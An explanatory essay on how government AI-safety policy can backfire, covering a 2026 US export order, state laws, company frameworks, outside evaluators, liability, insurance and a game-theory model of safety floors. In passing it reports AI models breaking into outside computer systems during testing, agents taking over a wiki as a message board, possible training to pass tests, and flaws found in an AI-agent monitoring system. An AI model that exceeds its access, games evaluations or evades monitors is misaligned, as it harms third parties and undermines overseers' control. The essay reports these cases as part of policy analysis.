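# When government action on AI risk can backfire, and how to analyse a proposed AI policy before adopting it

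## Government action on AI risk, and what would make it counterproductive

Governments use laws, licences, tests, export controls and other powers to reduce the harm that powerful artificial intelligence (AI) might cause. Most of the concern is about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. These models might help people build weapons or break into computer systems, or might escape their developers' control. Government action can lower these risks, leave them unchanged or raise them. A US order of June 2026 illustrates how a measure meant to reduce AI risk might increase it.

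On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, after officials learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities, the US government barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either version. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut both off for everyone.

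Many security professionals thought the order, which was meant to keep a hacking tool away from attackers, would help attackers instead. More than 50 security leaders signed a letter, reported in Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026), arguing that defenders would find and fix fewer flaws while hackers kept using rival models of similar ability, including China's Kimi. Within days, nearly 150 had signed. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) added a longer-term worry that AI companies that fear punishment may remove abilities defenders rely on. Even parts of the National Security Agency lost Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), though the agency may have kept earlier versions.

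Nobody has shown that attacks rose. The government lifted the order after 18 days, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early users, including the security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco, kept a preview version throughout. The government's reasons are also unclear. Hoefer (2026) noted in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that nearly everything known about the order was secondhand, much of it from parties with a stake. According to a single-source account, officials feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it, but Anthropic says officials never raised this concern. If the account is right, the order may have prevented more harm than it caused. The June order makes the mechanism believable, but the size and even the direction of the effect remain uncertain.

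### Kinds of intervention

An intervention is any use of state power meant to change AI risk. The main kinds work in different ways:

- A law sets standing duties. California's SB 53 obliges the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.
- A licence makes an activity depend on official permission. The June order took this form: Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, its own employees included, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains.
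- An export control limits what foreign buyers or users can obtain. The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a push in both parties to tighten those limits.
- In a test, officials examine a model or its safeguards. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did this with Fable 5's safeguards, before and after Anthropic revised them.
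- A ban makes an activity illegal, as UK law does with creating or possessing AI-made child sexual abuse images.
- An investigation looks into what a company has already done. New York's attorney general announced a unit for AI enforcement in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.
- A subsidy pays for something the market undersupplies. New York has launched a research centre at a state university to evaluate advanced AI independently, with $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.
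- A contract condition uses the government's power as a customer. Mondaq's *License To Model* describes proposed US terms that would give agencies free rein over the AI tools they buy. Those terms would weaken developers' own limits on use, a reminder that state power can push risk in either direction.

Interventions also differ in what they target. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) distinguishes rules for models, rules for particular uses, and rules for the companies that build the models. For frontier AI, it favors rules for companies, largely because the technical features of dangerous models change so fast.

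### Why governments act at all

The usual argument for government action begins with an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. For example, a hypothetical company worth $100 billion plans to release a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million because it cannot lose more than it is worth. A $500 million safeguard that halved the chance of damage would reduce the expected damage to society by $1 billion and the company's expected loss by $50 million. The safeguard would be worth its cost to society, but a company that considers only its own finances would not buy it.

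Poor information makes this worse. Customers cannot reward the safer of two models if they cannot tell which it is. Developers may not know either. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected, and that safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable.

Competition discourages caution, because a company that takes precautions can lose customers to rivals that don't. To catch misuse of Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customer data for 30 days. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this change "carries real costs for us with customers". But Anthropic made the change without a law requiring it, so the example also shows that competition doesn't always prevent caution.

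Economists call the combined result a market failure, in which companies making sensible decisions for themselves produce less safety than the public would pay for. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at AI companies, concluded that self-regulation was a useful first step but probably not enough. They wrote that the models of 2023 did not yet appear to pose severe risks to public safety. The evidence for such risks has since grown stronger. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, cites models that have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

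All this gives governments a reason to look for a remedy, but it does not establish how large the shortfall in safety is or whether a given rule would reduce it.

### Three senses of "counterproductive"

People who call a policy counterproductive may mean quite different things, and a hypothetical example helps to separate these meanings. Suppose that, with no new rule, a country faces a 2% chance each year of an AI disaster costing $100 billion, so its expected harm is $2 billion a year. Legislators are considering four policies.

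| Policy | Yearly chance of disaster | Expected harm | Cost of the policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 2% | $2.0bn | none | $2.0bn |
| State archive of model files | 3% | $3.0bn | $0.1bn | $3.1bn |
| Permit for every business use | 1.5% | $1.5bn | $4.0bn | $5.5bn |
| Licence for developers | 1% | $1.0bn | $0.6bn | $1.6bn |
| Independent audits | 1% | $1.0bn | $0.1bn | $1.1bn |

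A policy backfires, in the narrowest sense of the word, when it raises the risk it targets. For example, a government might require developers to deposit copies of their models in an archive so that inspectors can study them. If the archive has weak security, thieves can steal the models from one place instead of several.

The permit scheme makes disaster less likely, but it delays so much useful work in hospitals, laboratories and offices that people lose $4 billion a year to save half a billion. It leaves the country worse off than the archive does, though it would look like a success to anyone who considered only the danger.

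Developer licences are worth $400 million a year more than doing nothing, but audits would deliver the same safety for $500 million less. Strictly, a policy is counterproductive only if it leaves people worse off than they would be without it, so the licences are not counterproductive. Critics still have a fair complaint if passing the licence law uses up the political will that could have produced the audits.

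Opponents of the June order made all three complaints. The security leaders alleged a backfire in their letter. Anthropic complained about the losses from recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over what it called a narrow flaw. It also argued for what it considered a better alternative, in which government could block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. The first complaint needs data on attacks, the second needs evidence of what users lost, and the third needs some reason to think that a statutory process would have caught real dangers in time.

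### The baseline

In each case the comparison is with a baseline, which is a forecast of what would happen without the proposed intervention, including the actions of companies and courts and the effects of existing law. The baseline differs from the present day because models improve, companies change their safeguards and other laws come into force while legislators debate.

The useful baseline for judging a release is what attackers could do without it. A common mistake is to use a world free of risk as the baseline, which makes the gap in Fable 5's safeguards enough to condemn its release. Anthropic suspects that no developer can close every such gap. If that is right, the same standard would stop every release. When Anthropic tested older and weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find, and every model tested could write the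 same demonstration attack. If those results hold, the order did little to limit what attackers could do with that technique. However, the results come from the company subject to the order, and they have no bearing on the reported fear of copying.

Critics of regulation make the opposite mistake when they compare a clumsy rule with an imaginary market in which every developer tests carefully. A claim of market failure needs evidence of what companies do now, what they skip, and how that harms others.

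Claims of government failure need evidence too. Officials can lack information, react to the latest alarm or write a rule that catches the wrong conduct, and the companies they oversee may gain influence over them (regulatory capture). For example, the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) acknowledges that the criminal ban on child abuse images also kept developers from testing whether their models would produce them, and proposes letting designated organisations run the tests. A government has little reason to invent a flaw in its own law, so this is strong evidence that the ban blocked a safeguard. The document does not estimate how many images earlier testing would have prevented.

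Ziosi describes an evidence dilemma in which governments may lock in ineffective policies if they respond early, or leave people exposed if they wait. Doing nothing therefore needs the same scrutiny as the other options.

### The law in December 2026

Existing law is part of the baseline, and in the United States most of the law written for frontier models comes from the states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations (a compute threshold) and places the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must publish a report on each new model and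 give employees a way to raise concerns. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Fines for large developers reach $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same two thresholds, shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours, requires large developers to register with the state and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time adds independent audits. None of the three laws sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) identifies this gap in California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*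 (2026) defends the emphasis on disclosure on the grounds that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

The European Union's AI Act is broader and also covers AI used for purposes such as hiring and medical devices. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

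Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (December 2, 2026). The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. President Trump has tried to override state AI laws by executive action. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). One of its two sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive. Democrats take control of both chambers in January under a Republican president, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the scope and timing of any new law are uncertain.

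Federal officials can still act in the meantime. The June order relied on a 2018 export statute, and that same month the White House reportedly pressed the AI company OpenAI to limit its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks through informal negotiation. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe such improvised uses of older laws as a debt that makes later regulation harder. They also make the baseline hard for developers to predict. Anthropic, for example, received its order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, in a letter that did not specify the security concern behind it.

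## The protection that exists without new rules

A new rule can weaken protection only where some already exists, so predicting the rule's effect starts with assessing how good that protection is. Some of it comes from law, but much of the protection against frontier AI risk comes from private safeguards, the precautions that companies take without a legal duty. Outside evaluators check some of these safeguards, and customers, courts and insurers can give companies reasons to keep them. Protection varies greatly between companies and is weakest against the largest possible accidents.

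### Companies' own frameworks and tests

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they plan to take if a model has them. Some precautions set the developer back. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't release them to the general public until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime it let selected partners use them for defence. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, says the company probably lost a good part of a several-month lead as a result, in a reply to a critic that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprinted in full in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei has an interest in making the loss sound large, but Anthropic did delay the release.

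The weakness of a framework is that the company can rewrite it. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped an earlier commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the result a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can alter it at any time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop novel biological or chemical weapons. The updated thresholds may well be better, but outsiders have to take the company's word for that.

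Critics have found the plans weak even as written. Two nonprofits graded them in mid-2025, and Anthropic scored highest, with a C+ from one and 35 out of 100 from the other, according to Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025). Those grades are more than a year old. More recently, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in 2026, said that AI companies were not nearly careful enough and that the problem lay deeper than specific rules, in their culture. His statement is quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

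### The record on voluntary promises

The best systematic evidence on whether AI companies keep their voluntary commitments comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers eight commitments that the White House obtained in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limits. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 signatories. A company scored a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had taken the relevant step. Two researchers scored each of the 480 answers separately, agreed on about three-quarters of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

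The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies.

Comparing the commitments with each other reveals more about what drives companies. All 16 published what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. On the security of model weights, the companies averaged 17%, and 11 scored zero. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Only Anthropic gave evidence of a programme to detect insider threats.

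These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, though it might have a good reason not to publish. Some signatories do little model development, so the promise about weights hardly applied to them. Other scores are too generous. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-made images and sound, but half the companies passed automatically because they made no models of that kind. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour, since a company may have done the same things without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend promises that are precise, suited to each company's business and publicly verifiable.

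### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can look at what a company does not publish. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Even preparing for a METR visit can help a company find problems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 test records had found three incidents in which its models broke into outside computer systems. In August, while assembling records for METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

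METR gave its most direct judgement on private safeguards in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (behaviour at odds with what their developers intend). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

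METR agreed that the risk was low in July 2026 because the models' ability was limited. Limited ability is not a safeguard, and it disappears as models improve, so the agreement gives anyone forecasting a baseline little assurance about 2027. The review was also light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it removed nothing.

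METR has had deeper access since then. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also found that the public report understated how much Anthropic's research was speeding up. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. At OpenAI, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, found faults in the system that monitors the company's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). OpenAI says it has patched the faults that affected its live safeguards. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in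 OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators had not verified the repairs, could publish only a broad summary, and could not reveal on their own what OpenAI had cut from it.

Donors fund METR, which takes no fees, but companies give it free use of their models and decide what it sees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough, citing social ties between METR's and Anthropic's staff and Anthropic's power to withdraw access. Amodei has promised evaluators access like that of employees and compared the arrangement to bank supervision. But bank examiners do not depend on a bank's goodwill, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) judges the arrangement far from their standard of independence. METR has still criticised companies in public. In May 2026,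 for example, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the public version. But METR's dependence on companies limits the evidence it can show.

A more basic problem is that auditors need something to audit against, which greater independence would not provide. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in her own name, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She adds that companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. A law that required audits would face the same problem.

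Federal testing is also part of the baseline. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department examine models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. A presidential order in June set up a wider voluntary review. Three months later, the government had still not published the framework for that review. Advocacy groups requested its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

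### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Each company promised four layers of control. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies and the White House set dates for these layers on December 3.

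| Layer | Promise | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire by December 31, 2026 |
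| Board committee | Receive the reports and see that the company acts on them | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It carries no penalties, and no agency supervises it. The National Law Review adds that the Accord sets no qualifications for auditors and no duty to publish what they find. A company that publicly breaks its word could still face action from the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices and has already subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI.

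For some signatories, most of this is not new. In October 2025, Anthropic published Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) with an internal review and a METR review of it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). OpenAI's foundation has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees practices across the company, according to the introduction to Christiano's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026).

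The Accord may add more at Nvidia and xAI, which were not among the four companies in METR's exercise. For the others, it mainly turns an occasional, invited review into a standing arrangement with a set date. Whether that improves safety will depend on which auditors they hire, because an auditor that depends on fees from the companies it examines has a reason to please them that METR lacks. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, so the Accord could also become the draft of a future rule.

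### Customers and reputation

Customers put the most pressure on a company to make its product safe when they are the ones harmed. A bank that loses files because of a faulty AI model will change supplier. If the same model helps a stranger attack a water company, the bank loses nothing and may never hear of it. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) makes the general point that market pressure helps prevent accidents involving a product's own users but does much less to prevent harm to outsiders. The catastrophes that worry governments would mostly harm outsiders.

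Customers can even push AI companies toward weaker safeguards. Anthropic strictly filters biology questions to stop people from using its models to build weapons, and it accepts that the filters also block legitimate research. Customers bear all the inconvenience of these filters and get almost none of the benefit. Amodei says that biologists joke about the restrictions and that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

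Reputational pressure depends on people finding out what a company has done. Moody (2026) wrote on the technology site Techdirt that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and that OpenAI had apparently known for months before the news became public. Companies also share part of their reputation. Trout notes that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's name, so the company that caused it would bear only part of the loss.

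### Liability

People harmed by an AI system can sue its developer, which gives the developer a reason to take care even where no regulator has foreseen the danger. This works as long as the company could afford to pay the damages. For example, a hypothetical developer worth $50 billion could spend $30 million a year on a safeguard that halves a 1% yearly chance of a $20 billion accident. The safeguard would save the company $100 million a year in expected damages, so the company would buy it.

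Liability fails when the damage exceeds what the company is worth, as with the $100 billion company described earlier. If the same safeguard instead halved a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it would save society an average of $500 million a year. The company has only $50 billion to lose, so it would save just $25 million a year and would not buy the safeguard.

Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof. The example overstates the incentive that liability creates, because it assumes that every victim sues, proves what caused the harm and wins. Hope of a government bailout would weaken that incentive further. But the problem shrinks as companies grow. A developer worth $1 trillion would face the full expected loss and would buy the safeguard, and in November 2026 Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest stock market listing in history. Liability may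 therefore restrain the richest developers better than small ones with similar models.

### Insurance

A company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard. But the insurer now has a strong reason to prevent those losses, and it can charge careless companies more, inspect them, make cover depend on particular precautions, leave part of each loss with the policyholder or refuse cover altogether. Trout asks when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, so that insurance reduces harm overall.

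Compulsory insurance can encourage safety when a company would otherwise be judgment-proof. Suppose a law required the $50 billion developer to carry $200 billion of cover. Ignoring overheads, an insurer would charge $200 million a year for a 0.1% annual risk of the catastrophe and $100 million for a 0.05% risk. By halving the risk, the $30 million safeguard would cut the company's premium by $100 million, so the company would buy it.

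That works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard halves the risk. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced risks to win business, or have encouraged policyholders to comply superficially and hide information. A kind of catastrophe that has never happened is especially hard to price.

For frontier AI, Trout favours a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, to cover the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A single insurer has no competitors to undercut, and joint ownership gives each developer a stake in the others' safety. He would bar a developer from relying on an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would still bear the risk. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research. He concludes that such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless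 government requires the cover. Such insurance is therefore a rival policy proposal that could also backfire, and it should not be counted in the baseline.

### Speed and competition

The best argument for relying on private safeguards is that companies can change them quickly. Cotra notes that after the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety. Anthropic's expanded search for incidents took weeks. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the act's rules for high-risk uses will not apply until December 2027. A company's engineers also know things about a new model that legislators could not have known when writing a statute a year earlier.

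The same freedom lets companies loosen their safeguards just as quickly, and competition gives them a reason to. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Two months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its own about twice as fast as a year before. Amodei says this is because a company can raise its rivals' standards only if it stays at the frontier. That may be true, but it also means that Anthropic's least cautious serious rival helps to set the limit on how cautious Anthropic can be. The change to Anthropic's framework is consistent with this, but Anthropic may also have thought the old commitment was badly designed.

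Competition weakens some safeguards more than others. Safeguards that customers value, or that cost little, survive well. Those that delay a release, annoy paying users or protect only people who aren't customers are at risk, and several of the best examples come from a single company. A new rule could do the most damage at the few developers whose precautions already go beyond what any law requires, because it could displace those precautions. There is much less to displace at the companies that could document only about 40% of what they had promised.

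## How a rule can lead companies to do less for safety

A safety rule can cause displacement, a fall in private safeguards, even if every company obeys it. A company's spending on safety depends partly on what it expects other companies to do, and a rule changes those expectations. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how this could leave a product less safe than it would be with no rule. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2026.

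### Two companies, one product

In the model, two companies build a product one after the other. A developer makes a general-purpose AI model, and a deployer adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. Events happen in this order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer's model, for the deployer's finished product, or for both.
2. The developer chooses how much to invest in safety and in performance, or stays out.
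3. The deployer sees the result and adds to it, or stays out.
4. The product earns revenue, which rises with its final safety and performance, and the companies split the money in a fixed proportion.

Each company's payoff is its share of the revenue minus the cost of its own investment. Costs are quadratic, so each extra unit of safety costs more than the one before. If either company stays out, both get nothing. The developer chooses its investment by predicting how the deployer will respond. A minimum safety level imposed on the deployer applies to the finished product, so any safety the developer has already supplied counts towards it.

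### A worked example

An earlier version of the paper also solves a simpler game that leaves out performance. Suppose revenue equals the product's total safety, each company receives half of it, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. If the developer adds *a* and the deployer adds *b*, then:

- the developer's payoff is (*a* + *b*)/2 − *a*²
- the deployer's payoff is (*a* + *b*)/2 − *b*²

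Without a rule, each extra unit of safety brings the deployer half a unit of revenue and costs it 2*b*, so it stops at *b* = 0.25, whatever the developer has done. The developer adds 0.25 for the same reason. Total safety is 0.5, and each company's payoff is 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.4, less than the companies were already achieving. If the developer adds nothing, the deployer has to supply the whole 0.4. The developer then receives half of 0.4, or 0.2, and spends nothing, so it does better than its earlier 0.1875. The deployer's payoff falls to 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04, still better than staying out. Total safety drops from 0.5 to 0.4.

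Before the rule, the developer would have been worse off adding nothing, because the deployer would still have added only 0.25 and the developer would have received 0.125. The floor makes free-riding profitable because it forces the deployer to fill the gap.

The same calculation shows that any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. A developer that adds nothing receives half the floor, so it prefers to add nothing once that half exceeds 0.1875, which happens when the floor is above 0.375. The deployer will supply the whole floor alone as long as its half of the revenue covers the cost, which holds up to 0.5. Total safety then falls to the level of the floor. The worst floors are those just above 0.375, which reduce safety by almost a quarter compared with having no rule.

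| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Total safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Product must reach 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.2125 |
| Developer 0.05, product 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.2225 | 0.065 |
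| Developer 0.3, product 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A safety floor of 0.6 on the product alone raises safety, but the developer leaves nearly all the safety work to the deployer, which earns nothing. A floor on the developer alone also raises safety. Combining a token floor on the developer with a weak floor on the product still lowers safety.

Floors of 0.3 on the developer and 0.6 on the product raise total safety to 0.6, and each company's payoff rises to 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21. The companies gain even though the rule only removes options, because without it each ignores the half of the revenue that its own safety work earns for the other, and both do too little. They could promise each other to do more, but the deployer moves last and would gain by breaking its promise, and the developer knows this. A rule that binds both makes the promise believable, which is why Laufer and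 colleagues call it a commitment device. In this example, the companies do best when each adds 0.5, for a payoff of 0.25 each.

### When backfiring occurs

These results do not depend on the particular numbers. In the full model, which includes performance, Laufer and colleagues prove that some safety floor for the deployer backfires whenever costs are quadratic and both companies would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. The second condition excludes cases where work on one makes the other so much more expensive that a company would invest in only one.

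Bargaining over the revenue doesn't remove the problem. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 games with different floors and revenue splits, and some floors backfired under each of the three bargaining methods they tried. The split affects how wide the range of backfiring floors is. If the developer in the worked example received only 10% of the revenue, it would gain less from free-riding, and only floors between 0.475 and 0.5 would backfire.

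In the model, a floor never backfires if it applies only to the developer or if it is above the level of safety that the companies would have reached anyway. Whether a floor is weak therefore depends on that level, which changes over time. A floor that is demanding when legislators draft it can be weak by the time it applies if ordinary practice has improved. The regulator can reduce this danger by covering both companies and by raising the floors as practice improves.

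### How far to trust the model

Nobody has measured this effect in the AI industry. Laufer's own article on the research, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), cautions that the model does not measure any existing law. Three of the model's assumptions matter most.

The first assumption is that revenue rewards safety. This is reasonable for a hospital choosing software that summarises medical notes, because mistakes would hurt its own patients. It is much less reasonable for a catastrophe that would mostly harm people other than the customers. If customers pay nothing for a protection and companies have no other reason to supply it, companies would provide none without regulation, so a regulatory floor cannot reduce it. But a company may protect outsiders because it fears lawsuits or bad publicity, or because its staff care. Those motives could have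 the same effect as revenue in the model, and a rule could then displace the protection they support.

In the economic model, safety is also a single number, and a unit from one company counts as much as a unit from the other. In practice, the developer and the deployer do different safety work. A deployer can add human review of medical summaries, but it cannot secure the developer's copy of the model weights, and Laufer notes that it cannot easily identify weaknesses inherited from the original model. This makes any cutback by the developer more harmful. It also makes it harder for the developer to free-ride, because a deployer that cannot fill the gap may fail to meet the safety floor, leaving the developer with no sale. A badly designed test is more worrying, because a deployer could pass it with paperwork while the inherited weakness remained. Adapting an AI model can also undo some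 of its safeguards, a possibility the economic model excludes.

Finally, the regulator in the model detects and punishes every company that doesn't comply. If deployers could cheat, a developer that knew this would stop relying on them and go back to adding 0.25. A developer that wrongly expected deployers to comply would cut its own safety work, and nobody would make up the difference, so poor enforcement could cause a larger loss than the model predicts.

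Real markets also have many deployers. A developer that supplies the same model to hospitals, banks and game studios might sell less to the studios if it relied on rules for hospitals to make the model safe. Laufer and colleagues leave competition among deployers to later research. Their work is good evidence that a well-meant safety floor can backfire, and it helps in deciding whom a rule should cover, but it cannot show how likely a particular law is to backfire.

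### When the minimum becomes the norm

A rule can also weaken safeguards at the companies it covers. Before the rule, a careful developer may do extra testing because nobody knows how much is enough, and customers or courts might later blame it for doing too little. Once a law sets a minimum, the company can point to its compliance. Managers who want to release a model sooner can use this to argue against any precaution beyond the minimum.

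Suppose four developers each test a new model for one week and a fifth tests for eight. A law then requires at least three weeks, and all five test for exactly three. Average testing rises from 2.4 weeks to 3, so the law appears to have worked. But if the fifth developer's model is by far the most capable, losing five weeks of testing on it could outweigh the two weeks gained on each of the others.

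A rule can also lead companies to do more for safety. Safety staff can use a legal duty to win arguments they would otherwise lose, and a company that no longer fears being undercut by careless rivals may find extra precautions easier to afford. Which effect is larger depends on why a careful company was careful before the rule. A regulator can reduce the risk that companies do less by stating that compliance is not a complete defence in court, and by requiring companies to explain publicly any reduction in their existing safeguards.

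California's SB 53 makes large developers follow the safety frameworks they publish. That gives the frameworks legal force, but it also makes an ambitious, specific promise riskier than a vague one, because the company is more likely to violate it.

### When a penalty becomes a price

The classic evidence that a fine can increase the conduct it punishes comes from Israeli day-care centres. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. Some parents collected their children after closing time, which forced a teacher to stay late, but the centres at first charged nothing for it. After four weeks, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents more than ten minutes late. The other four served as a control group.

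Late pickups at the six centres rose over the next few weeks and settled at about twice their earlier level. The control group showed no such rise. The six centres removed the fine at the start of week 17, but parents kept arriving late at the higher rate until the study ended.

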